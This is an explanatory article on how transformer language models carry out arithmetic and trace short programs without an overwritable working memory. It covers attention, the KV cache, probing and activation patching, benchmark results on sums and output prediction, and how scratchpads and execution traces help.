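# How language models calculate and run code in context without a dedicated working memory

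## What does it mean to compute without a working memory?

A language model is a neural network that takes in a text and predicts how it continues. Most language models today are transformers, a design that *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) proposed for machine translation. Users now give these models sums and short programs, and often get the right result, even for a program that someone wrote a minute earlier. In-context computation means that the model carries out a calculation or program in the prompt while its weights, the numbers set during training, stay the same.

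Most ways of calculating need somewhere to keep intermediate results. Someone who multiplies 17 by 6 in their head remembers 60 while working out 42. A computer puts the 60 in a register, a small storage cell in the processor, and reuses the cell once it no longer needs the number. A transformer has no such cell, which makes its ability to calculate puzzling. One hypothesis is that it uses parts that serve another purpose as a working memory.

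A short program will serve as the example: `x = 3; y = x + 4; x = y * 2; print(x)`. It sets `x` to 3, `y` to 7 and then `x` to 14, so it prints 14. Anyone who stops at the first `x =` will answer 3. A reader has to work out the latest value of `x`, which doesn't appear in the text.

### How a transformer produces a token

Software first splits the text into tokens, which can be words, pieces of words, digits or punctuation marks. Each token occupies one position, and the model represents it there with a vector, a long list of numbers. The vector then passes up through a stack of layers, 96 of them in OpenAI's GPT-3. Each layer has two parts, attention and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which both read the vector and add their results to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running vector the residual stream. After any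 layer, it is the sum of the starting vector and everything the layers so far have added. After the top layer, the model turns the vector at the last position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. One such run from bottom to top is called a forward pass.

Attention is the only part that moves information between positions. It consists of several heads working side by side. At every position, a head computes three shorter vectors from the residual stream: a query, which encodes what the position is searching for, a key, which encodes what it offers as a match, and a value, which is what it passes on when another position selects it. For position *i*, the output of the head is, as Arola-Fernández, Khadraoui and Arenas (2026), in *Everything in its right place*, write it,

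$$o_i=\sum_{j\le i}\frac{e^{q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d}}}{\sum_{l\le i}e^{q_i\cdot k_l/\sqrt{d}}}\;v_j$$

where *d* is the length of the query and key vectors. The head multiplies its query with each key to get a score, scales the scores, and puts them through the softmax function, which makes them positive and makes them add up to one. It then mixes the values in those proportions. Three positions with scaled scores of 3, 1 and 0 would contribute about 84, 11 and 4 per cent. A read by attention is therefore a blend in which one item may dominate, whereas a computer fetches exactly what sits at an address. Vaswani and colleagues knew that this averaging costs resolution, and used several heads per layer (eight in their model) to counteract it.

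The sum runs only over positions up to *i*, so a position can take information only from itself and earlier positions. The formula also ignores the order of those positions, so designers have to add information about position separately. The example depends on this information because both statements that assign to `x` match a search for "the value of x", and the model has to favour the later one.

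The MLP processes each position separately, with the same weights. It multiplies the position's vector by a matrix, sets negative numbers to zero, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. Roughly, heads carry information to a position and the MLP transforms it.

To write a reply, the model picks a token from its probabilities, appends it to the text and runs again. Appending a token can't change the keys and values at earlier positions, so the software stores them in the KV cache. *Cartridges* (2025) divides the process into two phases. In the prefill phase, the model computes the cache for the whole prompt. In the decode phase, it generates one token at a time and adds new keys and values to the cache.

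The cache entry at a position holds more than a record of the token there. Each layer computes keys and values from its own input, which in every layer above the lowest includes what lower layers gathered from earlier text. *Asymptotic Behavior of Transformers* (2026) makes this point in a mathematical setting: in a model with several layers, the stored vectors depend on the context in which the position arose. If `x` is 3, the model has everything it needs to work out 7 at the token `4` in `y = x + 4`, and the cache entry for that `4` could include the 7.

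### What is missing

An ordinary processor runs the example using a program counter, which holds the address of the current instruction, and memory cells, which hold the values and have addresses of their own. The first statement puts 3 in the cell for `x`, the second puts 7 in the cell for `y`, and the third replaces the 3 with 14. When `print(x)` runs, the cell holds only 14, so the processor doesn't have to work out which value of `x` is meant. The counter can also jump back to an earlier instruction, so the same circuits can run the same instructions as many times as the program requires.

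Poggio Lab, a research group at MIT, argues that a transformer resembles this machine, with keys and values as the memory, attention as a "fuzzy GOTO" that finds the relevant item, and the MLP as the processor. The comparison works for reading and processing but not for writing, because no position can alter what an earlier position has stored. The 3 stays in the cache as long as the text does, and a 14, if the model computes one, is stored elsewhere.

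Recurrent networks, the standard design for text before 2017, come closer to the computer in this respect. They read a text in order and keep a single hidden state, which they recompute at each token from the previous state and the new input. Attention began as an addition to such networks. Quanta Magazine's *Is ‘Attention’ the Essence of Intelligence?* (2026) traces it to translation work that Dzmitry Bahdanau began as an intern in Montreal in 2014. Vaswani and colleagues kept attention but removed the recurrence, and with it the state that each token updates, because a network that must finish one token before it starts the next cannot process a training text in parallel.

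Transformers and recurrent networks are less different than they seem. In *Transformers are Multi-State RNNs*, Oren, Hassid and colleagues (2024) show that a transformer generating text can be described as a recurrent network whose state is the KV cache and has no size limit. They also cut the cache to a fixed size, in some cases an eighth of the original, and lost little performance on long texts. But a transformer with a full cache adds new entries without removing old ones. When `x` changes, a recurrent network can overwrite the old value, while the transformer keeps both values and has to select the right one.

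Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some attention heads and MLP neurons erase part of the residual stream within a single position, by reading what an earlier layer wrote and adding its negative. This does not erase information at other positions or the keys and values that lower layers have already produced.

So a transformer lacks both a store that later steps can overwrite and a loop within one forward pass. Each layer runs once and passes its result to the next. Researchers can add the loop. The Decoder's *Math needs thinking time, everyday knowledge needs memory* reports on a German team whose small models, with 12 layers and about 200 million parameters, can repeat each layer's computation before moving on. With up to three repeats, the model scored 22 per cent higher on mathematics than the same model without repeats, but hardly better on everyday knowledge. It also scored 6.4 per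 cent higher on mathematics than a conventional 36-layer model that used as much computation.

Psychologists use the term "working memory" in a different sense. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025), drawing on the psychologist Alan Baddeley, defines it as a limited-capacity mechanism, under active control, that selects, maintains and transforms information for the current task. *Simulating Human Memory with Language Models* (2026) gives the usual figure for its capacity as about four chunks, each of which may be a complex idea. A model's context runs to many thousands of tokens, which makes it awkward to compare with human working memory. The tests also differ, as *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models* (2025) points out, because people in memory experiments see the items one after another and have to remember them, whereas a model usually has all of them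 in its prompt.

Papers disagree about whether a language model's stored context counts as working memory, mostly because they disagree about whether storage is enough. *Learning to Remember* (2026) counts the KV cache as working memory "by default", and *Memory for Large Language Models* (2026) calls it a growing working memory. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* describes the context window as a "passive, read-only buffer" that lacks the control that makes human memory *working* memory. Here, computing "without a working memory" means computing without an overwritable store like a computer's. An improvised working memory would do the same job with other parts.

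### Three places for an intermediate result

If a model does produce the 7 on its way to 14, there are three places where the 7 can sit.

| Place | How the result gets there | What can read it | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deeper layers at the same position | A layer adds it to the residual stream | Higher layers at that position | The stack runs out of layers |
| Cached vectors at an earlier position | A layer adds it there, and the layers above turn it into keys and values | Higher layers at every later position | No later position can correct it |
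| Written text | The model puts it out as a token | Every layer at every later position | Each token costs a forward pass |

The word "higher" in the table matters because a head in layer 10 reads keys and values that reflect the work of layers 1 to 9. Whatever layer 10 adds at a position can first be read in layer 11, at that position or any later one. Information can move rightward through the text and upward through the layers, but never down. The example needs three steps in sequence: add 4, double, and fetch the result for `print(x)`. If each step takes at least one layer, each must happen in a higher layer than the one before, however many positions the model spreads them over. Caching the 7 means later positions don't have to compute it again, but it doesn't allow a longer chain of steps.

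A forward pass has no internal loop, and a model can get around this only by writing text. The token it picks after the last layer goes back in at the first layer, and the next pass can use all the layers again. This creates a loop between passes, in which the text carries the state from one pass to the next.

Where a model can store intermediate results thus depends on how it has to answer. When it must answer immediately, it has only its layers and the cached vectors. Filler tokens, such as a row of dots between question and answer, add positions, each with its own residual stream and cache entries, but the text still holds no results. With chain of thought, the model writes out its steps before the answer, so it can also store results in the text. A model's success under one of these conditions is weak evidence about how it would perform under the others.

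### The hypothesis, and what would count against it

The hypothesis of improvised working memory is that the cached vectors serve as the model's working memory. The model computes each intermediate result at the position where the text first makes it computable, leaves it in the residual stream there, and fetches it by attention when needed. In the example, a head at the `4` fetches the 3, and some layer produces 7. At the `2` in `x = y * 2`, a head fetches the 7, and a higher layer produces 14. At the end, a head fetches the 14 rather than the 3.

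A position can't use information from later positions, so the model would have to do most of this computation before it reaches `print(x)`. It would compute the 7 and the 14 whether or not anyone later asked for them.

There are at least two rival accounts. The model might do all the calculation at the last position, which would collect the raw symbols (3, plus 4, times 2) from the prompt and work out the result step by step through its layers. Or the model might compute no intermediate results at all, because its training included so many similar snippets that it can go from the look of the program to a likely answer. A correct 14 is consistent with all of these accounts, though we would expect failures on unusual programs if the last were true.

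An experiment on the internal vectors can separate the two explanations better. It uses a second program that differs only in its first statement, `x = 5`, so `y` is 9 and the output is 18. The experimenter runs the model on this program, saves the vectors at the positions of `y = x + 4`, and inserts them at the same positions while the model reads the original program, which still contains `x = 3`. If the last position computes the answer entirely from the raw symbols, the answer should stay at 14. If later positions rely on what the second statement stored, it should change to 18. An answer of 18 would still leave some doubt, because the second statement could have stored a copy of the 5 and a later position could have done the adding, so one would also want to find the 9 itself in the saved vectors.

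The hypothesis could hold for only some steps or some programs. A model could store the 7 in advance and leave the doubling to the end, or use stored results in short programs and guess in long ones.

### Probes, the logit lens and activation patching

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read some property from a model's internal vectors. To look for the 7, one would run many programs of this shape, save the vector at the `4` from a chosen layer, and train a probe to predict the value of `y`. If the probe does well on programs outside its training set, the vector contains information about `y`. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews the problems with this method. One that is serious for arithmetic is that the probe may compute the value itself, since a powerful enough probe could find a 3 and a 4 in the vector and add them. Researchers therefore tend to prefer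 linear probes, and some compare the score with that on a control task with randomly shuffled labels, which a probe can learn only by memorizing. Even a clean result shows only that the information is present, not that the model uses it.

The logit lens needs no training. It applies the model's own output step to the vector from a middle layer, skipping the remaining layers, to produce a ranking of words. In GPT-2, a model that OpenAI released in 2019, this ranking often comes close to the final prediction well before the top layer. If 14 ranked near the top at a middle layer at the end of the program, that would suggest the model already has its answer. A number's absence from the top of the ranking is weaker evidence that the model has not computed it. After `y = x + 4` the next token is a semicolon, so the model need not hold the 7 in the form that its output step would turn into the word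 "7". *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) found the logit lens unreliable on some models, including BLOOM and GPT-Neo, and attributed part of the problem to drift, meaning that the same feature may take a different form from one layer to the next.

The experiment with 3 and 5 uses a method called activation patching, which *PatchLens* (2026) explains with landmarks. The model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The Colosseum prompt is then run again with one internal vector replaced by the corresponding vector from the Eiffel Tower run. If the answer shifts towards "Paris", that vector carried information that distinguishes the two prompts. Unlike a probe or the logit lens, patching gives evidence about what causes the model's answer.

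Activation patching results are easy to misread. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain that putting a vector from a working run into a spoiled one tests whether that vector is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while the reverse tests whether the behaviour needs the vector being replaced. The two tests can disagree. Suppose the model keeps the 7 both at the `4` and at the semicolon after it. Spoiling either copy alone leaves the answer at 14, so a researcher testing each separately would wrongly conclude that neither mattered. They also describe a related effect in attention heads: when researchers disable one, a backup may compensate, and in one case they cite it made up about 70 per cent of the loss. They stress that a patching result applies only to the kind of prompt that produced it. Patching on programs with two variables and single-digit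 numbers does not show what the same model does with ten variables, or with numbers too long to fit in one token.

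## How well do models calculate and predict a program's output when they must answer at once?

To answer at once, a model has to give its result without written steps or tools such as a Python interpreter. For the example program, it has to write 14 immediately after the prompt. If 14 is a single token, the whole calculation has to fit into one forward pass. A longer result takes several passes, and the model can read the digits it has already written. Those digits help less than they would on paper, where people add from the right and know each carry before they need it. A model normally writes the leftmost digit first, and that digit can depend on carries from every column to its right.

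Many commercial models also reason in hidden text before they reply, and asking for "just the answer" doesn't necessarily stop them. To be fairly sure that an answer is direct, researchers have to limit the number of tokens or turn the reasoning off.

### Early results

Three years before the transformer, Zaremba and Sutskever (2014), in *Learning to Execute*, trained an LSTM, a recurrent network with memory cells that it can overwrite, on short Python programs with assignments, if-statements, single loops and arithmetic. The network read each program one character at a time and then wrote the number that the program prints. Its accuracy fell with longer integers and more deeply nested operations. It reached 99 per cent on adding two nine-digit numbers, but Zaremba and Sutskever supplied the correct earlier digits before each prediction, so this figure is the accuracy per character. If errors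 were independent, the network would get a whole ten-digit sum right about 90 per cent of the time.

GPT-3 had no such special training. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced the model, reports its results on ten small arithmetic tests. With a few solved examples in the prompt, GPT-3 got every two-digit addition right and about 80 per cent of three-digit additions. *A survey on GPT-3* (2022) reports that accuracy fell to 25.5 per cent with four digits and 9.3 per cent with five. GPT-3 solved 29.2 per cent of two-digit multiplications and 21.3 per cent of problems that combine operations on single digits, such as 6 + (4 × 8). The last result is the most relevant to running programs, because the numbers are tiny and the difficulty probably lies in using one result in the next operation.

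### Sums and products in recent models

Even fairly small models now find short sums easy. In *Modular Arithmetic* (2025), the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3 made no errors on simple additions and subtractions, and OLMo 2 7B and Gemma 2 9B got at least 98.5 per cent right. All four were base models with no further training in arithmetic or in following instructions.

The leading models of 2025 still struggled to add long numbers. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and others for "just the answer" to 100 random additions at every length from 1 to 100 digits, or 10,000 sums per model. Accuracy fell well below 100 per cent for every model that couldn't run code, and most already made a noticeable number of errors at 20 digits. Some of these models can reason in hidden text, so the results may overstate how well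 models add when they must answer at once.

Most of the errors were of two kinds. In a close carry error, the model carries a 1 from a column that adds up to 9, or fails to carry from one that adds up to 10. In a misalignment error, it adds the numbers as though one of them had shifted sideways. Together these made up 92.4 per cent of Gemini 2.5 Pro's errors, 87.9 per cent of Claude Opus 4.1's and 62.9 per cent of GPT-5's. Apart from the effect of length, GPT-5 did better when the number of digits was a multiple of three. Its tokenizer cuts numbers into groups of three from the left, and Bie and colleagues think this explains many of the misalignments.

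Multiplication is much harder. Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026), in *Close enough?*, tested five models on 16,991 products, from one digit by one digit up to three by four. They allowed at most ten new tokens, which leaves hardly any room for intermediate steps. Qwen3.5-0.8B got 60.8 per cent right, Qwen3.5-2B 56.4, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B 50.4, Gemma 4 E2B 28.8 and Llama 3.2 3B 25.0. Gemma's accuracy was 40 per cent for two digits by two, 18 per cent for two by three, 2.6 per cent for three by three and 0.8 per cent for three by four. At the same length, products with more carries were generally harder. These models are very small, so the scores are weak evidence of what the largest ones can do.

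When Qwen3.5-2B answered wrongly, it missed by an average of 1.1 per cent of the correct value. When it got the tens digit wrong, the digit it wrote still had the correct parity (odd or even) 92.7 per cent of the time, against about 44 per cent by chance. The effect was weaker in the other Qwen models and absent in Gemma and Llama. Bolton and colleagues suggest that Qwen tracks a digit's parity more reliably than the digit itself.

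*Language Models Do Hard Arithmetic Tasks Easily and Hardly Do Easy Arithmetic* (2024) reports a related result for an older model, Llama 2, which confidently and correctly predicted the first digit of 592 × 392. The product is 232,064, and long multiplication produces the leading 2 last. The final 4 needs only 2 × 2, yet models do worse on last digits than on first ones, according to the survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026). This pattern is hard to reconcile with long multiplication, but it is what one would expect from a model that estimates the size of the answer separately from its exact digits.

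### Do these abilities appear suddenly?

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' scores. Arithmetic is one of its examples. GPT-3 models scored near zero on short additions, subtractions and multiplications over a wide range of sizes, then improved sharply at 13 billion parameters.

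Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the jump often comes from how answers are scored. Whole-answer accuracy gives no credit for an answer with one wrong digit. When they scored GPT-3's arithmetic by the number of tokens that needed changing to correct the answer, performance rose smoothly with model size.

The arithmetic behind this is simple. *Arithmetic with Language Models* (2023) distinguishes token accuracy, the chance that the next token is right, from sequence accuracy, the chance that the whole output is. If each digit is right with probability *p*, and errors are independent, an answer of *n* digits is right with probability

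$$P=p^n$$

Take six imaginary models, each larger than the one before, whose accuracy per digit rises in nearly even steps.

| Single digits right | Two-digit answers right | Ten-digit answers right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 0.1% |
| 60% | 36% | 0.6% |
| 70% | 49% | 2.8% |
| 80% | 64% | 10.7% |
| 90% | 81% | 34.9% |
| 99% | 98% | 90.4% |

The first three models look incapable on ten-digit answers and the last looks competent, although scores in the first column differ by no more than ten points from one model to the next. The same models improve steadily on two-digit answers. So whether an ability seems to emerge can depend on the length of the answer.

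Bie and colleagues found that close carry errors are roughly independent, so a sum with *n* close carries and an error chance of *p* at each is correct with probability $(1-p)^n$. Misalignments don't fit this formula because each one makes many digits wrong at once.

Wei and colleagues had already raised the scoring objection, but they considered it at best an incomplete explanation because they also saw jumps in classification tasks, where the answer is a single choice. For arithmetic with long answers, though, I think the scoring alone can explain an abrupt curve. The curve still matters to anyone who needs correct sums, since a total with nine right digits out of ten is wrong. A smooth score per digit also doesn't show that the model's internal method changed smoothly.

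People also use "emergent" in a separate sense, for an ability that nobody deliberately trained. GPT-3's addition was emergent in this sense, whatever the shape of its curve, but the LSTM's was not. For newer models it is often hard to tell, because developers now train them directly on code execution. *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* (Chen, Bucur and colleagues, 2026) reports Meta's finding that adding records of running Python programs to an 8-billion-parameter model's training raised its score on one output-prediction test from 44.6 to 73.9 per cent.

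### Predicting what a program returns

*CRUXEval* (Gu, Rozière and colleagues, 2024) tests models on 800 Python functions of 3 to 13 lines. Meta's Code Llama 34B wrote the functions, and the researchers removed any that required heavy arithmetic or that a good programmer couldn't work out in about a minute without notes. Answering directly, GPT-4 predicted 63 per cent of the outputs correctly and the best open models 44 per cent. GPT-4 reached 81 per cent when it wrote out steps. Later scores on the test aren't always comparable. *Qwen2.5-Coder Technical Report* (2024), for instance, reports scores of about 56 per cent for models that wrote out steps.

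GPT-4 got even a two-step function wrong. The function removes any `a`s from the end of a string, then any `e`s. Given `xxxxaaee`, it should return `xxxxaa`, because the first step finds no `a` at the end. GPT-4 answered `xxxx`, which would be right if the steps were reversed. Skill at writing code didn't guarantee skill at following it. Some models trained on output from GPT models scored over 20 points higher than Code Llama on a code-writing test, but not much higher on CRUXEval.

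The newest results are from Chen and colleagues, who used harder programs. Their 400 cases come from 371 Python and C++ programs, most of them solutions to difficult contest problems. Each program comes with one input that produces a shorter run and one that produces a longer run. In one case, the main loop runs 5 times on the first input and 1,002 times on the second. Two further questions ask for the values of some variables partway through a loop and just after it. The models had no tools, and the required answer format allowed only the exact output. With reasoning turned off or down, they scored as follows.

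| Model | Output, shorter run | Output, longer run | Variables inside loop | Variables after loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 46.2% | 32.9% | 7.8% | 12.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 19.2% | 14.5% | 0.2% | 0.5% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 12.2% | 13.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

GPT-5.6 Sol's lowest setting was "minimal" reasoning, so it may have reasoned a little before answering. At a higher reasoning setting, it got 93.0 per cent of the shorter runs right. The three direct settings produced no correct answers to the 120 questions about a routine from NetworkX, a Python library for analysing networks.

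The near-zero scores in the last two columns don't prove that the models keep no track of variables, because an answer there usually has to get several values right, as with the ten-digit sum. The 1,002-step case has three values. If each were independently right 14.5 per cent of the time, all three would be right only 0.3 per cent of the time, which is about where DeepSeek's scores lie. This comparison is rough, because the number of values varies from case to case and these questions also use a modified program and a stricter answer format.

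### Steps, loops and unusual operations

Longer runs lowered accuracy, but not consistently. In the Python cases with direct answers, the longer input turned 189 right answers into wrong ones and 121 wrong answers into right ones, out of 1,025 pairs. If the models got their right answers by working through every step, far fewer wrong answers should have become right. Some outputs may be easier to guess, or to derive by a formula, on the longer input. A longer run also changes the numbers the program handles and the branches it takes. When Chen and colleagues adjusted for the type of task and other factors, they found no clear evidence that total state over the run, a measure combining steps and stored data, predicted errors by itself.

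La Malfa, Weinhuber and colleagues (2025), in *Code Simulation as a Proxy for High-order Tasks in Large Language Models*, varied the programs more systematically. They told the models to think step by step, so the scores don't measure direct answers. However, they observed that most errors on straight-line programs came in responses that gave only the final result. Each condition had three runs of 30 programs. The models included GPT-3.5-Turbo, GPT-4, Llama 3 70B and several older or weaker ones.

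In programs without loops, Llama 2 70B, Code Llama 34B and Jurassic-2 Ultra got much worse with just 10 instructions. GPT-4 and Llama 3 70B held up better but also got worse when programs reached 30 instructions. Every model did worse on the logical operations `and` and `or` than on addition, subtraction or copying a value, perhaps because such code is rarer in training data.

La Malfa and colleagues tested models on loops nested up to nine deep. The better models' accuracy dropped most once there were more than two levels. The length of these programs grows only in proportion to the depth, while each level multiplies the number of steps, so prompt length can't account for the whole drop. GPT-4 did better than Llama 3 70B on these programs and wrote fewer tokens, which La Malfa and colleagues attribute to guessing by pattern matching. But a model could also take a valid shortcut, such as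 multiplying a number by a thousand when a loop adds it a thousand times, so a short response doesn't show whether the model guessed.

### Computing or remembering?

Early evidence from GPT-3 suggested that models may recall sums instead of calculating them. GPT-3 correctly answered 99999999 to 12345678 + 87654321, a sum that probably appears on many web pages. *Exploring Generalization Ability of Pretrained Language Models on Arithmetic and Logical Reasoning* (2021) reports that GPT-3 gave the same answer when the second number lost its last digit, although the correct sum was then 21111110. The survey *Language Model Behavior* (2023) reports that accuracy on arithmetic correlates strongly with how often the numbers occur in text collections. Models may be recalling answers, or they may calculate more accurately with numbers that were more common in their training data.

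Researchers can rule out recall by testing a model on problems it can't have seen, or by training a small model and holding some problems back. There are about 8 × 10³⁹ ordered pairs of 20-digit numbers, so a training set can contain only a trivial share of them. *Arithmetic with Language Models* took the second approach and trained a 701,000-parameter transformer on 12,288 of the 16,384 possible problems in a small binary addition task. A control version was trained on the same inputs with random outputs, which a network can learn only by memorising because they follow no rule. Success on the unseen sums has to come from something other than memorising.

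Researchers can test whether a model follows a program's code by slightly changing a familiar algorithm. La Malfa and colleagues did this with five classic algorithms and disguised the function names. They added the line `n = n + 1` to a test for prime numbers, so that it tested the next number, and made a sorting routine sort in descending rather than ascending order. The variants were about as long as the originals and took about as many steps, yet GPT-3.5-Turbo, GPT-4 and Llama 3 70B did well on the originals and significantly worse on the variants. Telling the models explicitly to simulate every instruction helped only a little. They seem to have recognised the algorithm and given the output of the standard version.

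The reverse test changes how a program looks but keeps what it computes. Jiang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Understand Intermediate Representations?*, compiled 164 C++ programs into LLVM IR, a lower-level language that compilers use on the way to machine code. The models judged whether statements about each program's output were true, and a model passed a program if it judged every statement correctly.

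| Model | Passed as C++ (of 164) | Passed as compiler code (of 164) |
|---|---|---|
| Code Llama | 131 | 44 |
| Llama 3.1 | 119 | 31 |
| GPT-4 | 118 | 59 |
| Gemma 2 | 100 | 32 |
| GPT-3 | 26 | 7 |

The language should have mattered much less if the models had executed the programs faithfully, though even a careful human reader would do worse on compiler code, because it is longer, breaks each line into many small instructions and drops most of the helpful names. A fairer test would rename variables or reorder independent lines without changing the length. The models also wrote out their reasoning here. The statements already contained the expected results, so a model could sometimes pass by judging that a result looked plausible. Jiang and colleagues found 35 programs on which GPT-4 had guessed from function names or patterns in the results.

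### Do models only approximate execution?

These findings have led some researchers to suspect that a model recognises the kind of program and fills in roughly what such programs return. Jiang and colleagues saw signs of this in the models' written explanations, which typically covered a whole program in five to seven broad steps. Given a program that deletes strings of odd length and sorts the rest, for example, the model skipped the deletion. La Malfa and colleagues describe similar behaviour in GPT-3.5-Turbo, which traced sorting algorithms through on shorter lists but often wrote only the sorted list when given 40 numbers.

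The arithmetic results show that models do more than look up answers they have seen before. Qwen3.5-2B, a model with 2 billion parameters, got 26.5 per cent of random three-digit products exactly right, although there are too many such products for most of them to have appeared often in its training data. Errors at borderline carries also look like slips in a calculation, since there is no reason why recalling some other sum would produce errors at those points in particular.

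A weaker version fits the evidence better, in which models do compute but rely on familiar routines and lose details that set a program apart from the usual case. This explains the modified algorithms, GPT-4's mistake with `xxxxaaee` and much of the gap between C++ and compiler code. But the best evidence for it comes from older models that wrote out their steps, and the newest direct-answer results don't compare familiar programs with disguised ones. Those results therefore don't show how much of GPT-5.6 Sol's 46.2 per cent depends on having seen similar contest solutions.

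In *Thinking Machines*, Asperti, Naibo and Sacerdoti Coen (2026) ask whether a model represents and updates a computation's state internally or only imitates the results through statistical patterns. State means everything that characterises a computation at a given moment, such as the contents of memory and the current place in the program. Output scores can't settle this question, and Chen and colleagues point out that a model could also reach the right answer through a formula.

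## What does writing the steps out add?

GPT-5.6 Sol got about twice as many of Chen and colleagues' shorter runs right when it could reason for longer first. The gain came from the text that it wrote before its answer. For the example program, that text might look like this:

| Line | Variables after the line, as the model writes them |
|---|---|
| `x = 3` | x: 3 |
| `y = x + 4` | x: 3, y: 7 |
| `x = y * 2` | x: 14, y: 7 |
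| `print(x)` | output: 14 |

To write the 7, the model has to fetch the 3 and add 4. Once the 7 is in the text, attention can fetch it in an early layer, so the model only has to double it to write the 14. The number of layers therefore limits the size of each step, not the length of the program.

The written states also make the current value of `x` easier to find. The latest line gives `x` as 14, so the model no longer has to work out which assignment to `x` came last.

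Writing the steps out also helps to stop small inaccuracies from building up, as *Show Your Work* (Nye, Andreassen and colleagues, 2021) points out. A vector can hold a value blurred between 7 and 8, and the blur can grow as later steps reuse it. Writing the value as a token forces a choice between the two. If that choice is wrong, later steps may use the wrong number as if it were correct.

### Scratchpads

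Nye and colleagues called the written steps a scratchpad. They fine-tuned models of 2 million to 1 billion parameters on sums of up to eight digits. For 29 + 57, the scratchpad gives 6 with a carry of 1, then 8 with no carry, then the answer 86. Above a certain size, models with a scratchpad learned to add and also solved some longer sums, of nine and ten digits. Models that saw the same sums without the steps failed even at the largest size.

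The scratchpad models had an advantage in training because every example showed them the intermediate steps. To check whether this explained the result, Nye and colleagues took models trained with a scratchpad and trained them further to answer directly. The earlier scratchpad training brought no significant benefit, which suggests that the models have to write out the steps while they do the sum.

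Python programs were harder. A model with 137 billion parameters learned to write a trace, which lists each executed line followed by the values of the variables. After training on 374 programming problems, it solved 5.1 per cent of the test problems, while a version that answered directly solved 10.3 per cent. Nye and colleagues then added 17,000 programs that the model had written to the training data. The version that wrote traces rose to 17.3 per cent, while the direct version fell to 5.1 per cent. A model apparently has to learn to write traces before they can help it.

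Jojic, Wang and Jojic (2023), in *GPT is becoming a Turing machine*, got GPT-3 to run loops without further training. Their prompt worked through a bubble sort of the list 2, 3, 1, 5, spelling out every comparison in the same rigid wording. Bubble sort repeatedly compares neighbouring numbers and swaps those in the wrong order. GPT-3 then had to sort a new list of five numbers and report how many swaps this took. Ordinary prompts scored 27 per cent at best, barely more than the 23 per cent from always guessing the most common answer. The worked example raised the score to 74 per cent, and a version that also recorded the loop counter in every state raised it to 100. Both prompts described the same algorithm, so much of the reliability seems to come from how completely the text records the state.

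Some traces were too long for GPT-3's token limit. One algorithm, which finds the longest subsequence that two strings share, has to keep a whole table of numbers in its state. For this task, Jojic and colleagues used software that cut the text after each step, leaving the model only the original prompt and the latest state. The model got 93 per cent of the short strings right. A transformer has no store that it can overwrite, so the external software made up for this by discarding the old state each time the model wrote a new one.

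### Models trained on execution traces

Armengol-Estapé, Carbonneaux and colleagues (2025), in *What I cannot execute, I do not understand*, compared several ways of recording a program's state. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on traces from a collection of more than 1.5 million runs of about 300,000 Python functions. Besides CRUXEval, they used programs that can run for a very long time. One of these, the Collatz program, repeatedly halves a number if it is even, or triples it and adds 1 if it is odd, and counts the steps until it reaches 1. Another simulates a four-bit counter.

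| What the model writes | CRUXEval outputs right | Collatz inputs right | Counter inputs right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the answer | 49.3% | 4 of 9 | 1 of 9 |
| All variables after every line | 78.7% | 4 of 9 | 4 of 9 |
| Only the variables that changed | 79.7% | 5 of 9 | 5 of 9 |
| One state that replaces the last | 73.3% | 8 of 9 | 8 of 9 |

On CRUXEval's short functions, every kind of trace helped, and traces that kept the history helped most. On the long runs, the model did much better when it saw only the code and the current state. One run of the counter required 14,055 correct predictions in a row. Each program was tested on only nine inputs, but the gap appeared in both programs.

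Discarding the history makes some string operations harder. Most of the errors on CRUXEval involved picking characters out of strings or other basic string operations. A model given only the current state has to count through the string again on every pass of a loop, whereas a model with the full history can find the character it took last and take the next one.

A model doesn't have to write out every step. Armengol-Estapé and colleagues trained another version to jump up to ten lines ahead, choosing the jump it was most confident about. It wrote an average of 2.9 states per function instead of 8.3, and scored 60.8 per cent instead of 73.3. The model's layers had to compute the skipped steps internally, and they did so less reliably.

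*CWM* (2025), by Meta's FAIR CodeGen Team, used traces on a far larger scale. It presents the Code World Model, a 32-billion-parameter model whose training data included traces of more than 120 million Python functions. Before each line of code, the model writes the local variables, with dots for any value that hasn't changed. In the example, it would write the 14 after the third statement but only dots for `y`, and would have to look further back for its value, 7. Meta reports that the model correctly predicts 94.3 per cent of CRUXEval's outputs. Traces also greatly improved output prediction in Meta's 8-billion-parameter model, but its score for repairing real software stayed at about 18 per cent, so getting better at following programs doesn't automatically make a model better at fixing them.

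*Debugging Code World Models* (Rahmani, 2026) examined where this model fails. The model got 85.0 per cent of CRUXEval right when it wrote traces in its own format, with a limit of 8,000 tokens. The trace reached this limit in 0.8 per cent of cases. Strings made up 46 per cent of the expected outputs but 73 per cent of the wrong answers. Rahmani suspects the tokenizer is the cause. It may treat `-.` as one token when it stands alone but split it differently inside `a-.-.b`, so a model asked to cut the string at `-.` would not find a matching token.

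### What happens inside a model that writes steps

A model that continues a trace needs the last state and the next piece of input. *Iteration Head* (Cabannes, Arnal and colleagues, 2024) explains how a very small transformer, with two layers and one attention head in each, finds both. In one task, parity, the model reads a row of 0s and 1s and writes, for each digit, whether the number of 1s so far is even (0) or odd (1). For 1, 0, 1, 1 it should write 1, 1, 0, 1.

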